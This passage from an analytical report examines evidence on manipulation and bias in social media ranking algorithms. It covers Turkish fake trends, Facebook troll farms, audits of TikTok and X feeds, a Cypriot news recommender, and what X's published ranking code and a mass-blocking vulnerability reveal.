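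Few of the attacks were about elections. Of 6,566 promoted keywords from 2019, 2,131 were illicit advertisements, mostly for betting sites, and 1,219 were appeals to the government, for example to create jobs for food engineers. Only 802 concerned party politics. The same group of accounts often promoted rival parties, which suggests that the attackers were selling a service and had no political aim. Nearly half of the 1,031 accounts the researchers examined seemed to belong to real people. Most of these people had probably lost partial control of their accounts, and some had political views that contradicted the slogans their accounts were posting.

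Elmas and colleagues notified Twitter of the attacks in July 2019 and again in June 2020. Twitter acknowledged them the first time and promised to forward the details to the relevant team the second time, but the attacks were still going on in February 2021. In 2020, TRT World reported that Twitter would add short explanations to some trends, and that Twitter's product managers called this "a small step in the right direction". The explanations may help readers understand a trend, but they do not stop the algorithm from counting deleted posts.

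By 2023, Elmas had identified more than 212,000 accounts that had taken part, and had counted six or seven mass removals by Twitter since 2018 (the paper gives both counts). The attackers quickly replaced the lost accounts, often with ones several years old. Elmas and colleagues had suggested changing the algorithm so that deleted posts count against a keyword, which would have made new accounts useless for at least this form of the attack.

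### Troll-farm pages on Facebook

In October 2019, the data scientist Jeff Allen finished an internal report for Facebook about troll farms, groups that work together to post provocative content for money or political purposes. MIT Technology Review obtained the report from a former employee and published it in September 2021. The figures below come from other outlets' accounts of the report.

Troll farms in Kosovo and Macedonia ran about 15,000 Facebook pages with mainly American audiences, according to the blog Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2021). Together, they reached 140 million Americans a month. Sydney Business Insights adds that troll farms ran the 15 largest pages for Christian Americans, 10 of the 15 largest for Black Americans and four of the 12 largest for Native Americans.

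The manipulated input was the content of the posts. Troll farms copied posts that had already attracted many reactions and published them as their own. Unlike the Turkish attackers, they did not need to fake popularity, because many of the likes and shares probably came from real people. This resembles a publisher adapting to engagement ranking, except that the people behind the pages disguised who they were.

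Three quarters of the Americans whom the pages reached, or about 105 million people, did not follow any of them. Allen blamed the ranking, writing in a passage quoted by Evangelical Focus that "it is our platform that is choosing to give" the troll farms their reach. Some of these people may instead have seen a post because a friend shared it, but Facebook would still be partly responsible, since its algorithm also ranks shared posts in the feed.

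Other figures from the report exaggerate how dominant the troll farms were. Salon's *Facebook allowed trolls to reach 140 million Americans a month* (2021) says the troll farms' pages combined would have been the largest page on Facebook, by 40%. Evangelical Focus reports that the farms' Christian pages had 20 times the audience of the next largest Christian page. Both comparisons set a large group of pages against a single page. A fairer comparison would also have combined the pages of each legitimate publisher or church network.

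The figures measure the pages' reach but do not show what that reach would have been under a different ranking or without copied content. Allen also judged the result by whether users had chosen to see these pages, not by a public promise from Facebook. The case is therefore good evidence that the ranking gave a large audience to people who hid their identity, but weaker evidence that the ranking departed from its publicised purpose. Most of what happened would have been compatible with a promise to show people posts they react to.

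Facebook's response seems to have been limited. Salon quotes Allen's conclusion that the company had not fundamentally changed its platform to make it resilient to troll farms. He left the company the month he finished the report, partly out of frustration that its leaders had "effectively ignored" his research, according to the former employee who supplied the report. When MIT Technology Review checked the story in 2021, five of the pages were still active.

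### PeaceData, a network with almost no audience

The network behind PeaceData was much less successful. PeaceData presented itself as a global news organisation with left-wing views. In 2020, Facebook linked it to the Internet Research Agency, the Russian group that had tried to stir up political conflict in the United States since the 2016 election. The site's operators hired freelance journalists, who probably didn't know who they were working for, and used Facebook accounts and pages to direct readers to the articles.

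Facebook did not find the network through unusual activity in its ranking. It began investigating after the FBI passed on information about what the group was doing elsewhere. It then removed 13 accounts and two pages. TRT World gives the following figures from Facebook:

- About 14,000 accounts followed at least one of the pages, but the English-language page had only a little over 200 followers.
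- The network spent about $480 on advertising, less than $2 of it on advertisements aimed at the United States.
- The posts received "nearly no engagement".

Twitter suspended five related accounts and said that most of their tweets had received few likes or retweets, if any.

These figures show no sign that the network affected the ranking. It had real journalists and a working website, but a feed that ranks by engagement is unlikely to show posts that nobody reacts to. Follower counts are a poor measure of reach, and the 14,000 followers made no visible difference here.

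The case does not prove that such operations are harmless. Facebook said the network was at an early stage, so its audience might have grown. The figures come from the platforms, which have an interest in showing that they acted in time. They also cover only Facebook and Twitter, and people could have reached the PeaceData website in other ways.

### Coordination, ranking and opinion

Reports of manipulation often conflate three claims: that accounts acted together, that this changed what the platform showed, and that readers changed their minds as a result. Evidence for one claim does not establish the next; the 13 PeaceData accounts, for example, acted together but changed almost nothing.

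| Case | Did the accounts act together? | Did ranking or reach change? | Did readers change their minds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish trends | Yes. In May 2022, 1,666 accounts deleted posts within the same minute. | Yes. Keywords reached the top five with little other discussion. | Nobody measured this. |
| Facebook troll farms | Yes, according to Facebook's own analyst. | The reach was very large, but there is no comparison without the manipulation. | Nobody measured this. |
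| PeaceData | Yes, according to Facebook. | There is no sign of it. | Nobody measured this, and hardly anyone reacted to the posts. |

The Turkish case comes closest to showing an effect on the public. In September 2018, attackers promoted a slogan meaning "Syrians get out". Newspapers discussed it, people argued about it on other websites, and at least five academic studies treated it as a spontaneous outburst of public anger. The attack clearly drew attention to the slogan, but many people who responded criticised it. Nobody knows how many readers became more hostile to refugees, or whether the main effect was to make such hostility seem more common than it was.

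Election results do not settle the question either. Before Istanbul's repeat mayoral election in 2019, government supporters used fake trends to accuse the opposition candidate, Ekrem İmamoğlu, of stealing votes. İmamoğlu won, but the attacks could still have cost him votes, or gained him some from people who disliked the accusations.

Researchers can test the claims about engagement and opinion separately, as Donati and Song (2026) show in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*. They varied the comments under a racial justice organisation's Facebook posts, reaching about a million American users. Comments opposing the organisation increased reactions, further comments and link clicks by 15% to 43% compared with no comments, while supportive comments had little effect.

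Posts with the critics' comments drew more engagement, but in a separate survey experiment, similar opposing comments made people's attitudes less progressive and reduced their donations to the organisation. A ranking that rewards engagement might show such posts to more people, although the experiment did not test this.

Donati and Song provide direct evidence that a small number of comments can influence opinion. But they measured the effect on attitudes in a survey, where people may pay closer attention than they do when scrolling through a feed. Their result also concerns arguments people could read, whereas a fake trend may consist of only a few words. Applying their findings to the Turkish slogans would require a separate test.

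### What remains undiscovered

These cases don't show how common manipulation is, because each came to light through an unusual circumstance. The Turkish attackers' tweets had a strange, recognisable style. A former employee leaked the Facebook report, and the FBI was already watching the group behind PeaceData. A campaign with ordinary-looking posts, no leak and no police interest would probably not appear among these cases.

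The Turkish study makes it possible to estimate how much one method misses. Its classifier flagged a trend only if the archive contained at least four deleted tweets of the recognisable kind. Since the archive holds 1% of all tweets, an attack with 400 tweets would leave four traces on average, but sometimes more and sometimes fewer. If the archive is a random sample, the chance of finding at least four is:

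| Tweets in the attack | Chance of at least four in the archive |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2% |
| 200 | 14% |
| 400 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

The attack with the slogan about Elon Musk used about 200 accounts and still reached first place in Turkey. The archive alone would have missed most attacks of that size, so the true number of fake trends was probably higher than the study's count. In the later study, Elmas caught more of them by also following 5,000 known attack accounts in real time, but this method works only for groups whose accounts the researcher has already found.

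The same problem affects the success rate. Elmas and colleagues estimate that 94.8% of attacks reached the trends list, but warn that the estimate may be biased towards attacks with many accounts. If small attacks fail more often, most of the failures are missing from the data and the real success rate is lower.

The Turkish figures are also not a reliable guide to other countries. Elmas and colleagues chose Turkey because they had seen so many attacks there, and part of their measurement fell in the week of a bitterly fought election. They looked for the same pattern elsewhere and found no clear case, but by 2023 Elmas reported attacks in Brazil and the United States too. Either the method had spread since the first search or the researchers had missed it.

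Selection also distorts how effective campaigns appear. Journalists have more reason to publish a leaked report about 140 million people than one about 200 people, while platforms have more reason to announce networks they stopped early. An average of such cases would therefore be a poor estimate of the typical campaign's effect. To get a better estimate, a platform would need to draw a random sample of highly ranked items and check each one for manipulation, whether or not anyone had complained about it.

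## Audits and user experiments on live feeds

An audit records what a live feed shows to chosen accounts or readers, so it can detect a skew even if nobody suspects a campaign or leaks a report. But auditors usually see only the feed's output, so a skew alone does not show that the feed was manipulated or that it departed from its publicised purpose.

### Four designs

| Design | What differs | What researchers hold constant | What they cannot control |
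|---|---|---|---|
| Test-account audit | one scripted trait, such as the party whose videos an account watches first | device, location, age, viewing behaviour and dates | what creators post, and how real people would behave |
| Audit with recruited readers | the readers' interests or instructions | the outlet, its articles and the dates | how closely readers follow instructions |
| Ranked feed against chronological feed | the feed setting, which researchers assign at random | the people, who are alike on average | changes the platform makes during the experiment |
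| Break in engagement data | the date | the account | everything else that changed around that date |

Test accounts are good for finding out how a feed responds to a signal, because researchers can make two accounts behave identically except for that signal. But scripted accounts have no opinions, so researchers need real people and random assignment to test whether a feed changes anyone's mind.

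### The TikTok audit

TikTok's "For You" feed determines almost everything a user sees, so users' own choices can explain less of any skew. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the feed treated Democratic and Republican accounts alike over 27 weeks of the presidential campaign.

Each week, they set up 21 new accounts on 21 identical phones and made the phones appear to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. All the account holders were supposedly 22 to 24 years old. A run took a week:

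1. The account watched up to 400 videos from channels that supported one party, for a minute each. Three accounts in Georgia skipped this step, to show what a user with no political history would see.
2. The account stayed inactive for a day.
3. It then watched ten recommended videos an hour, for up to ten seconds each, over six days.

The researchers paired Democratic and Republican channels with similar numbers of followers and likes, so that neither group of accounts was trained on more popular material. They also compared equal numbers of recommendations from accounts in the same state and week. They kept 323 of the 567 runs. The others failed, for example because TikTok suspended the account or a phone lost its connection. They had planned to require at least 500 videos per run but lowered the minimum to 150.

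The accounts received 284,093 recommendations, but the political results are based on far fewer. Only 26.2%, or about 74,000, had an English transcript. Based on these transcripts, three language models labelled 7,767 different videos as favouring a side. People also labelled a sample of videos without transcripts. Fewer of these were political, but the political ones leaned the same way as those with transcripts.

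### What the 11.5% and 7.5% mean

Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content that favoured their own side than Democratic accounts did (one sentence in the results gives 11.8%). Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content that favoured the other side than Republican accounts did. A video favours a side if it praises that party or attacks its opponent.

"11.5% more" sounds like a relative increase, but both figures appear to be percentage points. An invented example shows why. Suppose each account receives 100 political videos:

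| Account | Favour its own side | Favour the other side | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Democratic | 48 | 18 | 34 |

The Republican account receives 12 more videos that favour its own side, and the Democratic account 8 more that favour the other side. The researchers score a feed by subtracting the Democratic share from the Republican share, which gives +0.50 for the first account and −0.30 for the second. If the feed treated both parties alike, the scores would cancel out. Here they add up to 0.20, which is the 12 points plus the 8. The paper reports a skew of about 0.2, close to the sum of 11.5 and 7.5 points. (It describes the skew as one score minus the other, but that would give 0.80 here and would be positive even for a perfectly even-handed feed.)

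In this breakdown, attacks on an account's own party made up 8.4 of the 9 percentage points separating Democratic and Republican accounts in opposing content. Anti-Democratic videos had a 14.2% share among Democratic accounts, compared with 5.8% for anti-Republican videos among Republican accounts. Praise for the other party was rare, at 2.9% among Democratic accounts and 2.3% among Republican accounts. Ibrahim told PsyPost that the skew was not a general preference for Republican content.

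### Could popularity explain the skew?

Popularity alone did not explain how strongly the feeds leaned Republican. The researchers used 48 models (the methods section counts 39) to draw random samples of videos, giving those with more likes, comments, plays or followers a higher chance of selection. All of the samples leaned Republican much less than the real feeds did, and many leaned Democratic.

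The models have two weaknesses. They draw only from videos that TikTok had already recommended to the test accounts, not from everything on the platform. They also use only public engagement counts, such as likes, while TikTok also has data on how long people watch each video. If viewers watched attacks on Democrats for longer, a feed that ranked by viewing time would promote those videos without any rule about parties. The researchers estimate that a hidden engagement gap would have to be 9.4 times as large as the largest visible one to explain the whole skew. This makes viewing time a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because viewing time need not follow the same pattern as likes.

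Other research on the campaign gives some reason to take engagement seriously. Biswas, Sabet and Lin (2025) analysed 51,680 political videos for *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election* and found that toxic and partisan ones consistently attracted more engagement. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that attacks had more views and likes than praise, but the difference largely disappeared when they calculated engagement per view. A feed that recommended attacks more often would produce the same pattern, so high totals do not show whether the engagement or the recommendations came first.

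The starting videos may matter more, because eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to officeholders, while the Republican channels tended to belong to independent creators. TikTok may have classified the first group of accounts as interested in politics generally and the second as fans of a particular kind of creator. That alone could give Democratic accounts more opposing content. The Republican channels also posted slightly more attacks than praise, although the share of attacks an account watched at the start did not predict how many it received later. Repeating the audit with officeholders on both sides, or independent creators on both sides, would test whether the type of channel explains the difference.

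### Do scripted accounts behave like people?

Ibrahim and colleagues accept that their accounts, which watched ten videos an hour around the clock for ten seconds each and never liked anything, do not capture natural behaviour. They argue that both groups followed the same script, so differences in behaviour cannot explain the gap between them. This is a good answer to a platform that claims the script created the skew, but a weaker one to a platform that claims real users see something different, because real users' likes, searches and skipped videos might enlarge the gap or remove it. The audit also covers only an account's first week.

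The researchers therefore surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users. Republicans reported a larger increase in content favouring their side than Democrats did, by 1.44 points on a 0-to-10 scale. In *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, their account of the project, they write that this match gave them confidence that the skew was not a technical artefact.

The survey supports the audit only loosely. It asked how feeds had changed over the 12 months since March 2024, so it ran around March 2025, after Trump had won the election and taken office. Republicans may have seen more good news about their party because there was more of it. They may also have remembered their feeds more favourably. A stronger test would collect the recommendations shown to real users and compare them with those shown to scripted accounts.

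Ibrahim and colleagues say they cannot identify the mechanism, which could be a rule in the algorithm, the supply of videos or something else. They also do not compare the result with a specific promise by TikTok, though they describe the feed as recommending videos that match users' interests. The skew could count against such a promise, since accounts that had watched only Democratic channels received many attacks on Democrats. But TikTok could reply that these videos hold users' interest, because people watch videos that annoy them. A promise to treat the two parties alike would be easier to test, and the result would count against it whatever the cause.

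### The experiment with X's two feeds

In 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and a ranked feed, which reordered those posts and added others. This let outside researchers run an experiment without the company's help. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited American users through the polling company YouGov, assigned each one to a feed at random, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

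Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers analysed these groups separately, measuring the effect of switching the ranking on for people who started with the chronological feed and of switching it off for those who started with the ranked feed. The table shows average answers at the end of the experiment, in per cent.

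| View | Started chronological: stayed | Started chronological: switched to ranked | Started ranked: stayed | Started ranked: switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of policy priorities that Republicans favour | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Investigations of Trump are unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Negative view of Ukraine's president, Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |

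Switching the ranking on moved all three measures in a conservative direction. Across all questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). In a normal distribution, that would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Switching the ranking on or off did not measurably change which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party.

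Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that the team had not expected the effect to run in only one direction. This result may help explain why the 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no measurable change in political attitudes. That experiment tested only switching the ranking off, so it could not have detected an effect that persists afterwards.

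### Why the effect may last

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the ranked feed introduces people to accounts that they then follow. Among people who started with the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the ranked feed followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. Posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so switching the ranking off does not remove them. The researchers checked what participants would have seen in a chronological feed after the experiment. For people who had spent the seven weeks on the ranked feed, it contained 9 percentage points more posts by conservative accounts.

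The table fits this account, because after seven weeks the people who had switched to the ranked feed gave answers close to those of people who had used it all along. But this comparison is not randomized, because users had chosen their original feeds. Those on the chronological feed were slightly older and more likely to have a college education, and had deliberately changed the default setting. Such people might react differently to the same posts. Weighting the two groups to match on age, education and similar traits did not remove the difference between switching on and switching off, but it could not adjust for unmeasured traits.

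The effect of switching the ranking on is better supported because the researchers assigned the feeds at random, but the estimate is based on only 1,206 people. About 85% of all participants said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed. People who had to change feeds dropped out slightly more often (22.7% against 20.9%), but the researchers found that this did not explain the results. The effect seemed to come from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to compare parties reliably.

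### What the ranked feed promoted

Hundreds of participants also installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. A language model then labelled the posts.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
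| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The ranked feed promoted conservative posts more than liberal ones, but liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones by almost two to one. This partly reflects the sample, in which 46% of participants were Democrats and 21% Republicans. The largest change was in posts from news organisations, which fell by more than half. The drop was similar for liberal outlets (8.5% to 3.7%) and conservative ones (3.2% to 1.3%), so X's ranking seems to have demoted news organisations whatever their politics.

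A ranking that simply rewarded popular posts could have produced both changes, because posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes on average. The comparison adjusts for the user and the date of the survey but not for each post's popularity, so it cannot distinguish this explanation from a deliberate choice by someone at X to favour conservatives. Gauthier and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company. X had published source code a few months before the experiment, but the researchers measured what the feed did in practice.

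Whether X broke a promise depends on what it had promised. The finding is compatible with a promise to show posts that people react to, but it would be evidence that X broke a promise to treat political views equally. The fall in news posts would be evidence that X broke a promise to keep users informed through professional reporting. The shift in opinion does not itself break any of these promises, since a feed could change people's minds while working as its operator had announced.

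All the results describe X in the summer of 2023. The company could have changed its algorithm at any time, including during the experiment, without telling the researchers.

### Sudden breaks in engagement figures

When a platform doesn't offer two feeds, researchers can look for a date on which an account's views or likes suddenly jump. They compare the account with similar ones, because a busy news week may raise everyone's figures. In an invented example, an account's posts average 10 million views before the date and 20 million after it, while posts by comparable accounts rise from 5 million to 6 million. The first account's views doubled while the others' grew by a factor of 1.2, so it got 2/1.2 ≈ 1.67 times as many views as it would have if it had grown at the same rate as the others.

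The extra growth could have causes other than a change in the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues note that Musk publicly endorsed Trump in July 2024. If views of Musk's posts jumped that month, X might have started to promote them, but the endorsement could also have attracted new readers. Musk might also have posted more often or about more popular subjects. Other politically active accounts would be a useful but imperfect comparison, because none belonged to the platform's owner, who had just endorsed a presidential candidate.

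The choice of date matters as well. Engagement figures are erratic, so a program that searches a long series for the largest jump will always find one. Researchers can guard against this by fixing the date in advance or by checking whether earlier jumps were just as large.

Public counts of views and likes cannot show whether a rise in views came from a change in the ranking. If likes rise in step with views, the platform may be showing the posts to more people like those who had already seen them, or more interested people may be looking for them. The platform's own records would show how many views came from recommendations and how many from searches, profile visits or links on other sites. A sudden rise only in views from recommendations would be much stronger evidence of a change in the ranking. It would also suggest that the platform had broken a promise to rank every account by the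 same rules, unless those rules had promoted the posts because people were reacting to them.

### Testing a newsroom's own recommender

A news outlet can audit its own recommender more thoroughly than outsiders can audit TikTok or X, because it knows which articles the system could have chosen. *Modeling and Validating a News Recommender Algorithm* (Spyridou, Djouvas and Milioni, 2022) tested MyNews, a page of personalised stories on a leading news website in Cyprus. The outlet had advertised the service and invited readers to register. Its publicised purpose was to give readers stories that match their interests, which is fairly easy to test.

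The audit ran for ten days in April and May 2020 and involved 18 readers. Six collaborators each clicked on only one kind of news, such as politics or sport, while the other 12 read whatever they liked. A browser extension recorded their clicks, the 28 to 32 articles on their MyNews page and the articles on the front page. The researchers also collected everything the outlet published, about 207 articles a day.

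They divided a topic's share of the recommendations by its share of all published articles. A result of 1 means that the topic appears as often as it would by chance. These ratios follow from the paper's overall percentages:

| Topic | Front page, chosen by editors | MyNews |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Public health | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Sport | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Lifestyle and gossip | 3.5 | 0.7 |

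During the first spring of the Covid-19 pandemic, the editors gave public health more space than it would have had by chance, and MyNews gave it less than half as much as the editors did. This would be a serious failure for a service that promised to highlight important news, but it doesn't break a promise of personalised stories, and none of the six collaborators had instructions to read about health. By the same ratios, the editors favoured gossip more than any other topic in the table, so they are not a neutral standard.

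### How personal the pages were

The six collaborators provide the clearest test of the promise, because the researchers knew what each one was supposed to want. Spyridou and colleagues report a precision of 0.211 and a recall of 0.19. Precision here is the share of a topic's recommendations that went to the collaborator assigned to it. Recall is the share of that collaborator's page devoted to the topic. With six collaborators who received similar numbers of articles, a recommender that ignored their clicks would have a precision of about one in six, or 0.167. MyNews did only slightly better. The paper's counts allow a comparison for each topic:

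| Topic | Share of the assigned collaborator's page | Share of the other five collaborators' pages |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | 8.9% | 10.4% |
| International | 26.3% | 18.5% |
| Lifestyle | 5.2% | 3.3% |
| Local | 27.2% | 19.3% |
| Politics | 8.9% | 6.4% |
| Sport | 37.9% | 27.3% |

Five of the six collaborators received somewhat more news on their topic than the others did, while the one who clicked on economic news received less. The recommendations did not become more accurate over the ten days, although the system had more clicks to learn from.

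Spyridou and colleagues blame the design of the system, which had to fill about 30 places with articles from the previous 24 hours. Half of its choices were less than three and a half hours old. The outlet published only about 11 political articles a day, so politics could not have filled the page. It also published about 42 economic articles a day, but most appeared on an affiliated site that the recommender may have left out. Journalists' topic labels were also inconsistent. The researchers found 161, including "Greese" alongside "Greece", and reduced them to 33.

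These flaws probably explain only part of the failure. Eleven political articles could have filled more than a third of the 30 places on a page, but politics took up less than a tenth. The outlet published about 67 sports articles a day, almost a third of its output and enough to fill two pages, yet the sports reader's page was only 38% sport. The preference for very recent articles may have reduced the choice further. The recommender may also have given too little weight to readers' clicks, or needed more than ten days to learn from them.

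The audit found no sign of an attacker, and its results can be explained without one. The evidence that MyNews failed to deliver personalised stories is fairly direct, but it comes from a few readers over a short period. The outlet never said how closely the stories would match a reader's interests, so the audit is stronger evidence of poor performance than of a broken promise.

Unlike outside auditors, the outlet could change one rule at a time to find out which explanation is right. It could shorten the page to ten articles, admit stories from the past three days or include the affiliated sites, repeating the test with the same collaborators after each change. It could also test for manipulation on a copy of the system by giving some political articles the wrong label or a promotional headline and recording whose pages they reach.

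## What published code and legal disclosures show

A newsroom can test attacks on a copy of its own recommender because it has the code, the trained model and the data. An outsider would need all three to do the same with X. The company has published much of its ranking code since 2023, and European law requires further disclosures, but the public does not have the whole system. A disclosure may help outsiders check the operator's stated criteria but leave them unable to determine how the live feed behaves, or would behave under attack.

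### What X has published since 2023

On 31 March 2023, Twitter (now X) published most of the code behind its "For You" feed on GitHub, a website for sharing software. In posts quoted in *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* (2023), the company said it aimed to deliver "the best of what's happening in the world right now", which is too vague to test. Elon Musk set a more exact standard for the code release. According to BGR's *Making Good On Elon Musk's Promise, Twitter Open Sources Its Recommendation Algorithm* (2023), his "acid test" was whether outsiders could work out, with reasonable accuracy, what users would probably see.

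Twitter's 2023 code release could not pass that test. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explains that models learn how to rank tweets from records of how users reacted to earlier ones, so the code does not directly specify the ranking. Twitter withheld the models and the records, citing users' safety and privacy. In *awesome-twitter-algo*, igorbrigadir also lists settings, build tools and the code that retrieves candidates among the omissions.

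Twitter had already announced that paying subscribers would rank higher, and the code put a number on that advantage. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* (2023), from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, notes that a subscription could double a post's score among people who did not follow its author and quadruple it among those who did. Anyone who took "the best" to mean the most interesting or important posts could now see how much payment counted.

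X published the code for a new recommender on 20 January 2026. Musk promised to repeat this every four weeks with notes on the changes, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). Large updates followed in May and August.

| Part of the system | 15 May 2026 | 13 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Program that assembles the feed | published, but does not compile | published, with many more filters and settings |
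| Weights for likes, reports and other reactions | names without values | published |
| Trained scoring model | a small demonstration version | design published, live version withheld |

The developer Björn Roberg tried the May version and describes the result in *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile* (2026). The code refers to more than sixty parameters, such as "FAVORITE_WEIGHT" and "REPORT_WEIGHT", but the file with their values is missing. The demonstration model does run, and xAI's official description of the release, *x-algorithm* (2026), presents it as a working example of how the live system retrieves and then ranks posts.

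The missing values matter because the recommender estimates how likely a reader is to react to a post in various ways, multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. In this invented example, a like has a weight of 1:

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a report | Score if a report counts −10 | Score if a report counts −100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 0.2% | 0.080 | −0.100 |
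| Post B | 6% | 0.02% | 0.058 | 0.040 |

Raising the penalty from the smaller value to the larger one moves post B above post A, even though the program stays the same. Someone who has the code without the weights therefore cannot tell which post readers will see first.

The August release included the missing weights and made the published code 10 to 15 times larger, according to extracts from a TechCrunch report in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. But the probabilities still come from a trained model called Phoenix. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the release, lists Phoenix's live weights, some rule files and the method for building a user's activity history among the omissions. Several thresholds that determine when a filter acts appear only as the placeholder 9.99.

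This limits what the code can show about political bias. Wiedemann argues in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that the newer code is less transparent than it seems. He says earlier versions openly contained preferences for Musk's posts and measurements favouring Republican posts over Democratic ones, and that such biases are now inside the trained model. That is possible, but the published code cannot show whether the model favours one side. Testing this requires experiments on the live feed, such as Gauthier and colleagues' comparison of X's two feeds.

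### Checking that the published code is what runs

In July 2026, Musk promised to publish X's entire codebase "with no exceptions" after a security review. He also said X would invite outside reviewers to examine the running system and confirm that it uses the published code (Hall, 2026, *Elon to Open Source X's Codebase. Believe It When Git Happens*).

X gave outside researchers early access to the August release. According to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026), X says they trained and ran Phoenix on their own. This is evidence that the published code works, but not that X's servers run it. The researchers' training run also does not reproduce the live ranking, because the same program learns different preferences from different data.

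A stricter check would take place inside the company. Reviewers would compile the public code, compare the result with the program on X's servers, and then check the live settings and the trained model. The settings matter because large services use "feature switches" to turn parts of a program on or off for some users without changing the code. Roberg found that the entire feature-switch system was missing from the May release. Reviewers would also have to return regularly, since X could change the program between visits.

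Outsiders could instead apply Musk's acid test by predicting feeds from the published code and comparing the predictions with what users see. Without the live model, a mismatch would be hard to interpret, because it could come from the missing weights as easily as from a hidden rule. A close match would not rule out special treatment for a few accounts either. If a hidden rule affects one account in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 accounts has only about a 10% chance of including even one of them:

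1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

Testers who suspect special treatment for particular accounts should therefore examine those accounts directly.

X's new "Under the Hood" page gives some information about the live system by telling users whether X has put labels on their account or posts that could limit their reach. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X is first offering the page to a random selection of accounts that are at least a year old and have posted at least ten times in the previous month. Users have to trust X's records. The page also covers only labels, so a post that ranks low because Phoenix expects few people to like it may have no label.

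### The mass-blocking vulnerability

Soon after the 2023 release, someone reported a weakness in the code on GitHub under the title "Recommendation Algorithm Manipulation via mass blocks" (reproduced in jpluimers, *CVE-2023-29218*, 2023). On 3 April, three days after the release, the weakness received an entry in the CVE list, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities (MITRE, *CVE-2023-29218*, 2023).

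According to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry *CVE-2023-29218*, attackers can lower a target account's reputation score by arranging for many accounts to unfollow, mute, block or report it. X lists a component called tweepcred that calculates this score using PageRank, a method first developed for web pages that gives more weight to links from highly ranked pages. NVD does not explain how a block changes the score or how much reach the target loses.

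An account that usually gets 20 blocks a week might suddenly get 520. Perhaps 500 more people each decided that it posts spam, or perhaps it belongs to a journalist and someone asked 500 followers to block it. A ranking that only counts blocks would treat both cases the same way.

Twitter disputed the entry, and NVD added the company's response in June 2023. Twitter called the effect of negative signals on the ranking "a conscious design decision, rather than a security vulnerability". This is a reasonable defence of counting blocks, which can help a platform find spam, but it does not address coordinated blocking.

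INCIBE's *CVE-2023-29218* (2023), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10, or "high". This score comes from a general formula for software flaws and does not measure the effect on any account. One input is the level of privileges an attacker needs, which is set to "none" although blocking someone requires an account. Changing only that input to "low" reduces the score to 6.5, or "medium". In another input, a lower reputation counts as a serious loss of availability, as if the attack took a service offline.

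The case supports the claim that publishing code can reveal weaknesses, since outsiders found this one within days. It is much weaker evidence that publication helps attackers, a claim that Descampe and colleagues' critique of transparency also raises. NVD describes the weakness as "exploited in the wild in March and April 2023", but gives no target, no dates within those months and no measured loss of reach. Twitter published the code on 31 March, so anyone who used the attack earlier that month did so without the published code. People could also have guessed, without reading it, that mass blocking would hurt an account.

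Better evidence would be a burst of blocks against an account after the release, followed by a drop in its views from recommendations that similar accounts did not see. X has the records to check for this. If mass blocking was just as common and effective before 31 March, publication probably made little difference.

Kumari reports that X's August 2026 code release leaves out systems that use Grok, xAI's language model, to predict whether a post breaks the rules. X says publishing them would help people evade its rules or create spam. That is plausible, but withholding them also prevents outsiders from checking how often they wrongly flag ordinary posts.

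### A fault that X found itself

In July 2026, X announced that it had fixed a fault in its ranking, and did not suggest that an attacker had caused it. Nikita Bier, the head of product, wrote on 13 July that the algorithm had been missing data on people who follow each other. As a result, friends appeared less often in the replies to a user's posts, and the reply section felt "more like a battleground", according to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026).

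X says it meant its recommender to favour mutual followers, but the system departed from that intention because data was missing. The public learned of the intention only when X announced the fix. X did not explain how the data had gone missing, according to a passage from The Verge quoted in Birchtree's *X is a platform built for combat (they say they’re fixing it)*. Reading the code might not have revealed the problem, because a program can contain a correct rule for favouring mutual followers and still fail to favour them if it never receives the data.

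Some users had suspected deliberate suppression. Protos' *Crypto Twitter is back* quotes one who accused X of having "basically shadow banned" everyone who posts about cryptocurrency. (Shadow banning means secretly limiting an account's reach.)

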